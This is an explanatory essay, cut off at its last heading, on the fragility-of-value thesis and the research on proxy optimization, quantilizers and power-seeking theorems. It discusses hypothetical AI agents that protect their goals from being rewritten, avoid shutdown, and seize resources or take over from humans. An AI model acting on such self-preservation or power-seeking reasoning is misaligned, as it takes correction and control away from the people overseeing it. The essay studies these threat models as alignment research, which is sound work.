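# Fragility of value: whether powerful optimizers with simple values displace weaker ones with complex values

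## The claim and the three forms it takes

Fragility of value is the thesis that a future strongly optimized for values slightly different from our own would contain little that we prize. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put it forward in 2009. Writers on advanced AI and the long-run future often combine it with the claim that when a strong agent with a simple objective meets weaker agents with complex values, the weaker agents tend to lose the resources they live on, and the things they care about are lost too. Supporters often cite microbes, since fast-copying strains can crowd out slower ones.

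On a hypothetical island, one power plant supplies a machine and a town. The machine only builds copies of itself, and each copy needs a kilowatt to run. The townspeople want friendship, art and new things to see, and they need electricity for their kitchens, clinic and concert hall. Any power the town uses can't run copies of the machine. If the machine can take that power and does, the concert hall will lose electricity, and later the clinic will too, even though the machine has no hostility toward the town.

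The story leaves out why the machine wins. It may be stronger. It may be no stronger, and win because it puts no resources into concerts. Or there may be no machine, only a town that competes with other towns year after year and drops its concerts to keep up. Writers on the subject tend to treat these explanations as one, though evidence for one may not support the others.

### Optimizers, power and displacement

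An optimizer is anything that reliably pushes the world towards states that rank high on some measure, whether or not it thinks. The copying machine, the town and natural selection are all optimizers. For natural selection, the measure is the number of copies a gene leaves.

Optimizing power is how strongly an optimizer can concentrate outcomes on the states it ranks highest. Yudkowsky proposed a unit for it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Count all the possible outcomes, count those the optimizer ranks at least as high as the one it got, and compare:

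power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

With 1,024 possible outcomes, an optimizer that achieves one of its 256 favorites scores 2 bits, and one that achieves its single favorite scores 10. Each extra bit halves the size of the target. When some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, the measure weights each by the probability it would have if the agent did nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, includes these default probabilities in its setup.

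The unit does not depend on method, so money and weapons count the same as cleverness. But a high score does not mean its owner would win a contest, which depends on power over the things both sides need. Someone who puts twenty books in the one order she likes best has picked one arrangement from about 2.4 quintillion, which comes to 61 bits, but this would not help her stop an armed person from taking the shelf.

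One group displaces another when it takes the resources the other needs to exist or to pursue its values. Displacement is easy to confuse with falling behind. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or their numbers may not fall while their share of the total shrinks. If the town keeps all its current while the machine builds new plants and grows a thousandfold, the town's share drops from half to about a tenth of one percent, but the machine has not displaced it. Bostrom doubted that such an arrangement could last, since the town would have to keep a vastly larger neighbor out indefinitely.

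### What makes values simple

Values are simple if a short description can state them in full. Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea exact by measuring the length of the shortest program that prints a given thing. A one-line program can print a thousand letters of repeating ABABAB, but a thousand random letters almost certainly have no shorter description than the letters themselves, so the program has to contain them. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

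"Make as many of these as possible" is a short goal even for an elaborate machine, because "these" refers to a blueprint the machine carries anyway. Human values seem harder to state briefly. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, which includes consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, a just distribution of goods, and adventure. None of them obviously reduces to another, and each has further unstated conditions. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI asked for worthwhile happiness might offer a universe of tiny learning programs that collect high rewards. If corrected, it might offer a human brain with a wire in the pleasure center, and then a person in a flawless simulation. Each rejection depends on a condition that the earlier corrections did not include.

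Complexity here means the complexity of an agent's goal, not of the agent itself. A program that plays go better than any human may be enormous, but its goal of winning fits on a page along with the rules. An agent's plans can also be as complex as the world requires, so our copying machine might end up with mines, chip factories and a navy. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) notes a limit in the opposite direction, that a very dim system may lack the memory to hold complex motivations.

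The complexity of outcomes is also separate from the complexity of values. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, which far outweighs the rest: it wants to fill the universe with matter arranged for pleasure. Until the alien can do this, it lives much as a person would. Once it can, its complex values produce a uniform universe. Dai suspects that something like this could be true of people too. Most human wants are satisfied with limited resources, so the few that keep growing as resources increase might shape most of a future with abundant resources.

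The machine's ideal world, including its navy, has a short description as long as the range of possible outcomes does: "Go through every possible outcome and choose the one with the most copies." Yudkowsky similarly allows that a short program might pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared. But for practical purposes a description has to be one that somebody could use, and he sets this program aside because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and discard billions of intelligent species.

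### Why human values might be complex, and why fragile

Yudkowsky thinks human values are complex because of how they evolved. Natural selection favors genes only for the copies they leave, and *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why people do not want that one thing. He answers that no animal brain could have grasped that goal. The chain from eating an apple in the fall to storing fat, surviving the winter, mating in spring and having offspring in summer is too long for an animal to reason through. Brains instead evolved to reward nearby events that had tended to go along with reproduction, such as eating sweet food, having sex, gaining status, helping a sibling and finding things out. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get those rewards. This is why people have what he calls "a thousand shards of desire", and why they use birth control to have sex without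 reproducing.

The evolutionary explanation accounts well for why people have many drives. It is weaker as evidence about what they value, because people disown some of their drives; few would mind losing the craving for salt, for example. It remains an open question how many of their drives people would endorse after careful reflection, and the evolutionary explanation does not settle it.

The fragility thesis adds that getting human values almost right still loses almost everything. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialing a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to someone 90 percent like your friend. Yudkowsky supposes that an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and that an AI has 950 of them. If the missing 50 contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the happiness, the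 result could be worth nothing, rather than 95 percent of the ideal. If the specification left out only the love of novelty, the future might consist of people replaying a single perfect experience forever.

Value can be complex without being fragile. If a world's value were the sum of thirty equally valuable goods, losing one would leave twenty-nine thirtieths of that value, other things equal. Fragility requires a further condition. The goods might multiply instead of adding, so that losing any one of them reduces the total to zero, as in the case of the missing observer. Or other things might not stay equal, because a strong optimizer will give up all of a good that its objective omits to get slightly more of one that it includes. There are now theorems about when optimizing a proxy, a stand-in objective that agrees with the true one in many cases but not all, has this effect. *When is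 unlimited optimization catastrophic* formally defines the worst cases.

### The argument step by step

Two theses about motivation connect fragility to conflict, and Bostrom gave both their standard form. According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. An agent able to run a civilization might care only about counting grains of sand. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many of the same means are useful for a wide range of final goals. For example, energy and raw materials help with both calculating the digits of pi and running a concert hall.

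The argument then goes as follows.

1. Two agents need the same resources, and there is not enough for both.
2. One of them can take those resources from the other.
3. It has reason to do so.
4. What it makes of them is worth little by the standards of the agent that lost them.

If all four hold, the weaker agent loses what it needs, and the world ends up with little of what it valued.

The premises can fail separately. The machine might run on something the town has no use for, or it might be able to seize the plant but gain more by trading than by fighting. Only the fourth premise depends on the fragility of value. It extends the argument from paperclip maximizers to agents whose values are almost right. A world full of copying machines is worth little to a music lover even if value isn't fragile. The fragility thesis matters when the stronger agent also likes music, in almost the same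 way the town does.

None of the four premises involves the simplicity of an optimizer's values, so the argument also holds with the roles reversed. Suppose the town controls the island's power plant and the machine is a lone prototype in a shed. The town wants the electricity, so it unplugs the machine and powers things like a concert hall, which is worth nothing by the machine's measure. Hospitals do the same to bacteria when they sterilize surgical instruments.

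### Three versions

The numbered argument supports the power version of the claim, that more powerful agents displace weaker ones, whichever side has the simpler values. People may take it as a claim about simplicity because they expect the more powerful agent to have simpler values. There is some reason to expect that, since Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. But that affects which agents are likely to exist, and wouldn't help the sand-counting AI in a conflict with an equally powerful agent.

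The simplicity version says that among agents of equal power, the one with simple values wins because it puts no resources into anything else. Bostrom's 2004 paper gives an example involving uploads, human minds running as software. Some uploads insist on doing for themselves what specialists could do better, much as people now knit their own cardigans, and over time more efficient uploads outcompete them. The main objection is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that any way of gaining influence open to a group with one set of values is also open to a similarly sized group with other values. For example, the town can put off its concerts and build generators first. Instrumental convergence doesn't settle the matter either. Bostrom cautioned that among rivals of similar strength, the reasons for acquiring resources are complicated by strategic considerations that nobody fully understands.

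In the simplification version, long competition changes the competitors' own values, without any outsider having to win. It does so through selection, in which types that grow or copy themselves faster become a larger share of the whole. Selection can change values only if there is a supply of variants that want different things. Bostrom sketched a population this could lead to, one that works without pause at dull tasks to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, and that has lost humor, love, games and art because they no longer help anyone compete. The economy and its agents might still become more intricate while the things they pursue narrow to one, and Bostrom expressly left aside futures in which complexity itself decays.

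His evidence that this could happen is how far people are from it now. Someone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Human drives don't match what selection currently rewards, and given time and heritable variation, that gap could close. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky likewise grants that another billion years of natural selection might produce beings that want only to reproduce. Bostrom adds that this could happen even without a population, because an agent has reason to delete part of its goal if that part takes a lot of resources to store and almost never affects a decision. The 2004 paper argues against the belief that evolution can be trusted to improve things and disclaims any stronger conclusion, so none of this is a forecast. The process would also stop under lock-in, a state in which neither competition nor drift can any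 longer change the values that steer the future.

The island gives four positions an agent can be in.

| | Simple values | Complex values |
|---|---|---|
| **More power** | The machine controls the plant | The town controls the plant |
| **Less power** | The machine draws a trickle that the town could cut off | The town draws a trickle that the machine could cut off |

On the power version, a more powerful agent (top row) displaces any weaker one (bottom row), whether their values are simple or complex. This version doesn't predict which of two agents in the same row will win. The simplicity version applies only to agents in the same row, and favors the one with simpler values (left column). On the simplification version, agents in either row drift from complex values (right column) to simple ones as long as competition continues.

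Most of the vivid stories used to illustrate the claim have a strong agent with simple values (the top left cell) destroy a weak one with complex values (the bottom right). Because the winner is both stronger and simpler, the outcome cannot show whether power or simplicity caused the win. Separating the two requires cases where a strong agent with complex values faces a weak one with simple values, or where simple and complex rivals are equally strong. The useful evidence on simplification is a record of what a single lineage wanted before and after a long period of competition.

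## Why strong pursuit of nearly right values can destroy what people value

The fragility thesis implies that an agent with nearly the town's values could do the town almost as much harm as the copying machine would. Anyone who believes this has to explain how a small difference in values leads to a large difference in outcomes.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the usual explanation in *An even deeper atheism*. Two sets of values can agree closely about the situations people ordinarily meet. A weak agent can only choose among such situations, so its choices suit both. A strong agent can reach a far wider range of worlds, where the two may no longer agree. If the agreement breaks down completely, the best world by one set of values is no better by the other than a random arrangement of matter, which would contain no concert halls. Writers on AI call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's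 law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Carlsmith does not regard the explanation as a proof, since it leaves open when and why the agreement would break down.

His definition of value fragility extends the thesis to any two agents, human or not, whose considered values differ even slightly. The town and the agent that nearly agrees with it would therefore be equally unhappy with each other's ideal island.

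### A proxy with parts left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who relies on a robot but cannot tell it everything she cares about.

1. A list of numbers describes the world, one number for each attribute the person values. More of any attribute is better for her, other things equal.
2. Resources are limited. Raising any attribute uses some of them up, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
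3. The robot's objective is a proxy that mentions only some of the attributes.
4. The robot changes the world gradually, and in the long run it pushes the proxy as high as the resource limit allows.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality.

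Suppose the site starts with scores of 2, 2, 6 and 6, and no score can fall below zero. The robot might then take the site through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

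At first, increasing the proxy also raises the true value, from 16 to 20. After that, each further gain in the proxy lowers the true value. At the third stage, a tiny increase in revenue requires giving up seven times as much diversity. The designers would refuse this trade, but the robot makes it because its objective doesn't include diversity. In the final stretch, the proxy rises by 0.14 while the true value falls by 1.86.

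Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. As long as any diversity is left, the robot can give up a little more of it and use the freed room to increase revenue, so the process hasn't settled yet.

Their main theorem shows that the true value eventually falls below any chosen level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers put in the proxy and whatever route the robot takes. The theorem assumes that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any chosen level. Diminishing returns together with rising costs can produce this condition.

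In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the model covers only what he calls subset proxies, which leave out some attributes that matter. A person might instead list everything that matters but get the weights wrong. Neth still thinks subset proxies are worth studying, because people often cannot measure everything they value.

He also shows that the main theorem depends heavily on the floors. In his example, people value happiness (x) plus beauty (y), the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can fall below zero, and the proxy is happiness alone. The optimizer ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a slight gain for one that started with 2 of each. The theorem's condition also excludes any value function with a worst possible level, although a proxy can plainly do damage in those cases too.

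Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every possible world where it is at its floor is worse than today's. The earlier example meets this condition when the world starts with 3 of each attribute, but not when it starts with 2. When the condition holds, pushing the proxy to its maximum must leave people worse off than they began. The result applies only in the long run and does not establish how soon the decline starts.

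### A proxy that is wrong about a single state

An agent can also agree with people about almost everything and still be disastrous. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked which tests of similarity to human values would keep out the worst agents if researchers trained an agent until its values passed the test and then let it optimize the world.

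The paper defines an optimizer by how it changes probabilities, whatever its method. An optimizer starts with a probability for each possible state of the world, a value function to aim at and a level of power, and produces new probabilities. At zero power, the probabilities stay the same. More power never lowers the expected value of that function. As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves onto states close to the best available, and the expected value approaches the maximum.

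The paper calls a value function catastrophic if every optimizer that aims at it eventually drives expected human value down to the lowest available level, whatever the starting probabilities. It also defines partial catastrophes, in which expected human value ends at or below some chosen level. A value function does not meet either definition if even one optimizer aiming at it would leave expected human value above the relevant level.

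In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The trains crash if both turn.

| Switch setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four. Suppose it is a Boltzmann optimizer, one of the types the paper describes. It multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(power × agent's value), then rescales the results to add up to one. If all four settings start out equally likely, then at power 10 the crash has a weight of e¹⁰ and the best setting a weight of e⁹, so the crash is about 2.7 times as likely.

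| Power | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent had human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

If one number in an optimizer's values is wrong, the added power that would otherwise bring the outcome closer to the ideal brings it closer to the worst case.

Two theorems generalize the example to any finite set of states, with values between 0 and 1. The test caps the share of states on which the agent and people disagree. Under Theorem 4.1, if people give no state a score of 1 and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic value function can pass the test exactly when the cap allows at least one error. The proof copies human values and changes the worst state's score to 1. Ten switches have 1,024 settings and thirty have more than a billion, so a safe test soon has to guarantee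 complete agreement on an enormous number of states.

Theorem 4.2 covers people who give some states a perfect score and use at least three different scores overall. If P of the N states are perfect, a catastrophic value function can pass only if the cap is at least (P + 1) ÷ N. For its values to be catastrophic, the agent must underrate every perfect state and overrate the worst one, since otherwise some optimizer might settle on a perfect state. So the more states are perfect, the more error the agent's values can contain without being catastrophic. But values that aren't catastrophic in this strict sense can still be dangerous. Suppose people gave a score of 1 to the state where both trains go straight, and the agent gave a 1 to both that state and the crash. Its values would not be catastrophic, yet a powerful Boltzmann optimizer with the same even start would crash the trains half the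 time.

### Narrow errors and wrong weights

The paper's next model replaces the list of states with a continuous range, such as all the positions that a fixed number of atoms could occupy in a box. Human and agent values are numbers between 0 and 1 that vary smoothly across this range. The test now samples states at random and limits how often the two values differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Theorem 5.1 shows that a catastrophic value function can pass every such test, however small the tolerance and however rare the permitted disagreements.

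The proof adds a thin spike to human values at the state people like least, and makes small adjustments so that the spike is the single highest point. Random sampling will almost always miss the spike. In a ten-dimensional world, a spike a tenth as wide as the world in every direction takes up one ten-billionth of the space. But a powerful enough optimizer will still find it.

This result depends on what "nearly right" means. Suppose an agent's values were within 0.05 of human values in every possible state. By human values, its favorite state would then be at most 0.1 worse than the best one, because the agent could overrate its favorite by at most 0.05 and underrate the best by at most 0.05. It could not give a crash worth 0 a score of 1. An agent whose values are exactly right in almost every state can still make that error in the remaining states. Random tests provide evidence that an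 agent's values are right in almost every state, but they don't rule out a large error in a rare one.

The paper's third model addresses the gap Neth pointed out. The agent now cares about every attribute that people care about, and always prefers more of each, but it may weigh them differently. Suppose people value two goods as 2a + b, and the agent values them as a + 2b. If the resource limit is a + b ≤ 10, the best outcome for people is 10 units of a, worth 20 to them. The agent instead produces 10 units of b, worth 10 to them. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 100, the agent produces about 4.5 of a and 8.9 of b, worth 17.9 to people out of a possible 22.4. The same error in the weights loses half the achievable value in the first case and a fifth in the second, so the damage depends heavily on which trade-offs are possible.

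Other weightings can do worse. Theorem 6.1 concerns the frontier, the set of states where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. When the possible states are bounded, some agent that values all the right attributes will aim for the frontier state that people like least. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but might still spend the whole budget on the cheapest ingredients and serve a huge number of meals that nobody enjoys. Because such an agent always ends on the frontier, it could reach the worst of all possible states only if the range of possible states had an unusual shape, as the paper acknowledges.

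### How likely such proxies are

These theorems show that ruinous value functions exist and can pass demanding tests, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the spike in their proof unnatural, and expect that the most natural value functions to pass a strong test would suit people well. Estimating the risk would require specifying how likely training is to produce each value function. One option is to treat functions with shorter descriptions as more probable, since trained systems seem to favour simple solutions. But the length of a description depends on the programming language, and the choice of language can make the probability of any particular function as large or as small as one likes.

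Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go beyond existence and study average results. They ask how much information about human preferences an objective has to contain before a very capable agent can pursue it safely. Their lower bound is

bits needed ≥ D(threshold ‖ baseline) ÷ attainability

The threshold is the level of value below which an outcome counts as a catastrophe. The baseline is roughly what a capable agent would achieve with an objective chosen without any knowledge of human preferences, plus a margin for luck. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probabilities differ. Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single outcome that is easiest to reach if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in.

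With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues think realistic figures are far higher. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes. The objective would also need millions or billions of alternatives, because most safe outcomes would be unreachable.

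The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An agent that learned that one train crash was bad would have no reason to expect the next one to be bad. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups and giving everything within a group the same value. The paper argues that the requirement stays enormous if the outcomes in a group are about equally easy to reach. Real learning systems generalize in more varied ways, which the paper leaves to future work. Its analysis makes catastrophe the normal result when values have very little pattern, but human values have at least some.

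### Weaker optimization

In all these models, an agent with flawed values does less damage when it optimizes less. Marklund and colleagues point out that a robot with an untrained network would fall over, so an agent must be competent to do serious harm. They also prove that even an objective with very little information about human preferences can improve things if the designers choose it well and limit the agent's power by the right amount, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The proof requires only that some of the actions that look equally good to an uninformed agent are in fact better than others.

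One design for limited, or mild, optimization is the quantilizer, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from some top fraction of its options instead of always taking the one it rates highest. Suppose a junction has ten switches, giving 1,024 settings, and the agent mistakenly rates one crash setting highest. A maximizer chooses that setting every time. A quantilizer that picks from the top eighth of the settings chooses it once in 128 runs on average. However, it usually misses the best setting too. The protection also depends on errors being rare among the top options. At the junction with four settings, picking from the top half would still cause a crash about half the time.

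Another approach is to keep correcting the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, she can keep gaining by always naming the attributes that currently matter most to her. If the robot can also hold all the other attributes fixed, a suitable sequence of proxies leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that the person would need to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

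He suggests what he calls chill optimization, which requires less of her. She runs the proxy until things start to get worse, then stops and looks for a better one. For the recommendation site, that would mean stopping near a true value of 20. She still has to notice the decline in time and work out whether the proxy caused it, and the agent has to let her switch it off.

### Whether small errors ruin everything

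The researcher Katja Grace doubts that the values AI systems learn will be missing something essential. In the standard illustrations, she observes, somebody writes a description of a good future and forgets an entire ingredient, such as consciousness. A person describing a face in words might likewise forget the nostrils. But a machine-learning system trained on many faces makes different errors, and most of the faces it generates look right. Grace expects learned values to be imperfect in this milder way. Experiments are needed to find out how well present systems have learned human values, but her point weakens the argument that relies on forgotten ingredients.

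Grace's comparison is a weaker answer to the spike. A system can judge ordinary faces very well and still give its highest score to an image that isn't a face, and someone who searches for the highest score will find that image. An agent that only produces typical examples of what it has learned to value would rarely come across such errors, so the comparison is more reassuring about that kind of agent than about one that searches for extremes.

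Grace also questions the assumption that an AI would take over suddenly and then keep its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can keep modifying them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the systems as fast as their influence grows. Many existing agents and processes, including corporations and political contests, do not share broad human values, and laws and social pressure restrain them to some extent.

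The AI researcher Alex Turner reviewed the debate and argued that the question "is value fragile?" is incomplete. He defines fragility as how much the outcome changes when an agent's values change slightly, given a starting point and a way of turning those values into action. The answer may differ between an agent that maximizes unopposed and one that asks permission before doing anything irreversible, even if both have the same flaw. People who agree about the flaw can therefore disagree about fragility if one pictures a sudden takeover and the other a slow process with many chances to intervene. The railway example supports Turner, because the agent's mistake makes no difference at power 0 but loses nearly everything at power 50.

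Carlsmith has asked how extreme the optimization needs to be. The closer an agent's values are to human ones, the more the argument relies on extreme optimization. Even a halfhearted paperclip maker produces very little that people care about, but an agent with a slightly odd idea of honesty would mostly act as an honest person does until something pushed it into unusual situations. Carlsmith doubts that every sophisticated agent would optimize in an extreme way. Some might have many separate wants, or follow rules about how to act as well as goals for how the world should turn out.

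### Ordinary changes in human values

The economist Robin Hanson (2025) argues in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that the case against AI proves too much. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his paraphrase, they hold that nobody can tell from a mind's training what it will want once it is powerful, that it will probably want something strange, and that it will kill people to get it. They add that few possible minds feel joy, so the future will contain little of value.

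Hanson points out that the argument applies to human descendants as well as machines, since selection and culture will change them too. If a small group of those descendants is called "us" and a large group "them", it follows by the same reasoning that they will kill us. People today would then have to prevent any large group of changed descendants from existing, which hardly anyone believes.

Some people told Hanson that AI could change faster than human descendants would, or that human desires are harder to reshape. He answered that culture also changes values quickly and makes people quite pliable. He doubts that joy is rare, that an AI's training reveals nothing about what it will later want, and that people can influence AI only at the start. In a discussion of Hanson's post, Falk Lieder supported his doubt about training. Lieder argued that a taste for artificial sweeteners was predictable,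 because an animal that evolved to detect sugar will respond to anything similar enough. Erich Grunewald replied that the same method would not have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries.

The objection works well against the claim that any change in values is ruinous. It has less force against the theorems, which require an optimizer powerful enough to concentrate the future on the states it values most. Cultural change has so far involved many people, none of whom could control everything. But a human descendant with that power would meet the theorems' conditions just as an AI would, so the thesis implies that some purely human futures would also be ruinous.

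Carlsmith also asks whether people are "paperclippers" to one another. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering and might prefer an empty universe. The two groups think in similar ways and agree about most everyday choices, yet their ideal universes have almost nothing in common. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a life of perfect experiences inside a simulation, a future that Yudkowsky uses as an example of lost value. Taken far enough, this reasoning would lead each person to distrust everyone else with the future, and even to distrust themselves after reading a book that changed their mind.

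Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people, even with that much power, would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If the argument from extreme optimization fails when applied to humans whose values differ from one another's, finding out why could show how far it applies to AI.

### Many optimizers instead of one

Every model so far has a single optimizer. Carlsmith also asks about a future shaped by many powerful agents, each with slightly different values and none with exactly yours. The result might be no better. The agents could bargain their way to one combined objective and behave like a single optimizer. They could also divide up the universe, so that one fills its share with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks.

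Many people nevertheless expect a balance of power to help. Some hope that one of the agents will share their values, but an exact match is unlikely even among many. Others think that rivals would keep each other from the last, most destructive stretch of optimization. Carlsmith found no convincing example of this. He is more interested in the idea that agents who constantly have to deal with one another might create something healthier than any of them would alone, though he has no explanation for why the result would be better by your standards.

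The recommendation site suggests that several flawed optimizers can do better than one if they have different flaws and together care about everything that matters. Suppose one optimizer cares only about revenue and engagement, another cares only about diversity and well-being, and they split the resource limit equally. Each raises its own two attributes to 5, and the total is 20, the best possible. If neither cares about well-being, it falls to zero however they divide the rest. Optimizers that all come from the same kind of training are less likely to cover everything that matters between them. Having several optimizers also helps only when value adds up across separate places. If one agent fills its half of the island with music and the other fills its half with listeners who cannot cross over, the split fails because nobody can hear a concert.

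## Why a much stronger agent might take what weaker ones need, and why it might spare them

The step-by-step argument for displacement assumes that the stronger agent has reason to take what the weaker one needs. The copying machine has a use for the town's electricity, but having a use for something isn't always reason enough to seize it. People leave plenty of useful things with their owners.

### Why most goals call for resources

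In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems built for different purposes would tend to develop the same drives. Bostrom generalized the point in 2012 with the instrumental convergence thesis, from which he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue the same means.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney reviews the subgoals usually thought to help with almost any goal. An agent that no longer exists can't fetch coffee or make paperclips, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to survive. If someone rewrites a paperclip maximizer's goal, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to protect that goal. Gaining resources and information, reasoning better and keeping options open also help with almost any goal. Tarsney treats most of these as forms of power, meaning the ability to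 influence what happens.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and several colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. Their model world has a finite number of states. An agent moves from state to state forever, collects a reward in each, gives later rewards somewhat less weight, and always acts to get the highest total. The theorem takes any set of rewards and considers every way of reassigning them to the states. Suppose one choice keeps open all the long-run possibilities that another does, or an exact copy of them, plus others. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, at least as many reassignments favor the choice with more possibilities as favor the other.

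For example, a robot can shut down now, or stay on and settle permanently in a kitchen, a workshop or a library. These four endings are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, in an unknown order. Shutdown is worth the most in six of the 24 possible orders, and the robot stays on in the other 18. With 99 rooms to choose from, it would shut down in only 1 percent of the possible orders.

These fractions are probabilities only if every assignment is equally likely, and designers work to make some far likelier than others. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, repeats Ben Garfinkel's point that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but nobody concludes that the next car off the assembly line won't run. Whether training gives people as much control over an AI's goals as carmakers have over the arrangement of parts is an empirical question, and the theorem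 doesn't bear on it.

Tarsney wanted a result that assumed less about goals. His agent can have any preferences over final outcomes, as long as it maximizes expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. A lottery is an assignment of probabilities to the outcomes, and a position gives an agent more power if the agent can bring about a wider range of lotteries from it. Nobody knows the agent's goal. It is as likely to favor one outcome as another, and all that is certain is that it isn't indifferent among them. Tarsney proved results for four meanings of "wider range":

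| What the stronger position offers | How an agent with unknown goals chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker position offers, and more | More likely to take the stronger position |
| The same, with room to improve on the weaker position's lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to take it |
| A copy of the weaker position's lotteries with the outcomes swapped around, and more | At least as likely to take it |
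| Such a copy, with room to improve in every direction | More likely to take it |

A destroyed agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it can choose others too, so survival fits the first row and typically the second. All-purpose resources such as money and energy also roughly fit the second row. An agent that can reach such a position will even accept a small risk to get there.

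Few real choices are this simple, because most options close off something that others leave open. Tarsney also proved that if nothing is known about agents' goals, no ranking of every possible position by power can predict what they will choose. In a version of his proof with ten outcomes, the first position lets an agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25 percent, leaving about 8 percent for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the others equally prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid the one it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 25 percent instead of about 11.

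This problem shrinks as power nears its limit. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do about as well as possible, whatever its goals. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximizers unless their alternatives were already very good or pursuing it had very large downsides. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of rather little use for predicting what agents will do in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for that much power.

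One agent can have more power in this sense without anyone else having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, as with the machine and the town.

### From useful to worth taking

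The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. Money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, and that they would accept this consequence. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor theorems like Turner's show this.

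Thorstad also thinks ordinary flaws in an AI's values would not give it enough reason to overthrow people. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has the wrong values, but no obvious reason to overthrow anyone. He describes two flaws that would be serious enough. The AI might give far too little weight to people's loss of control, or it might have a goal it could achieve on such a scale that the gains outweighed the harm to people, however much weight it gave that harm.

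His argument is strongest against the inference that an agent will take resources because they are useful to it. It is less reassuring about agents whose goals let them keep gaining from extra resources long after a human would have lost interest.

### Goals that can be satisfied

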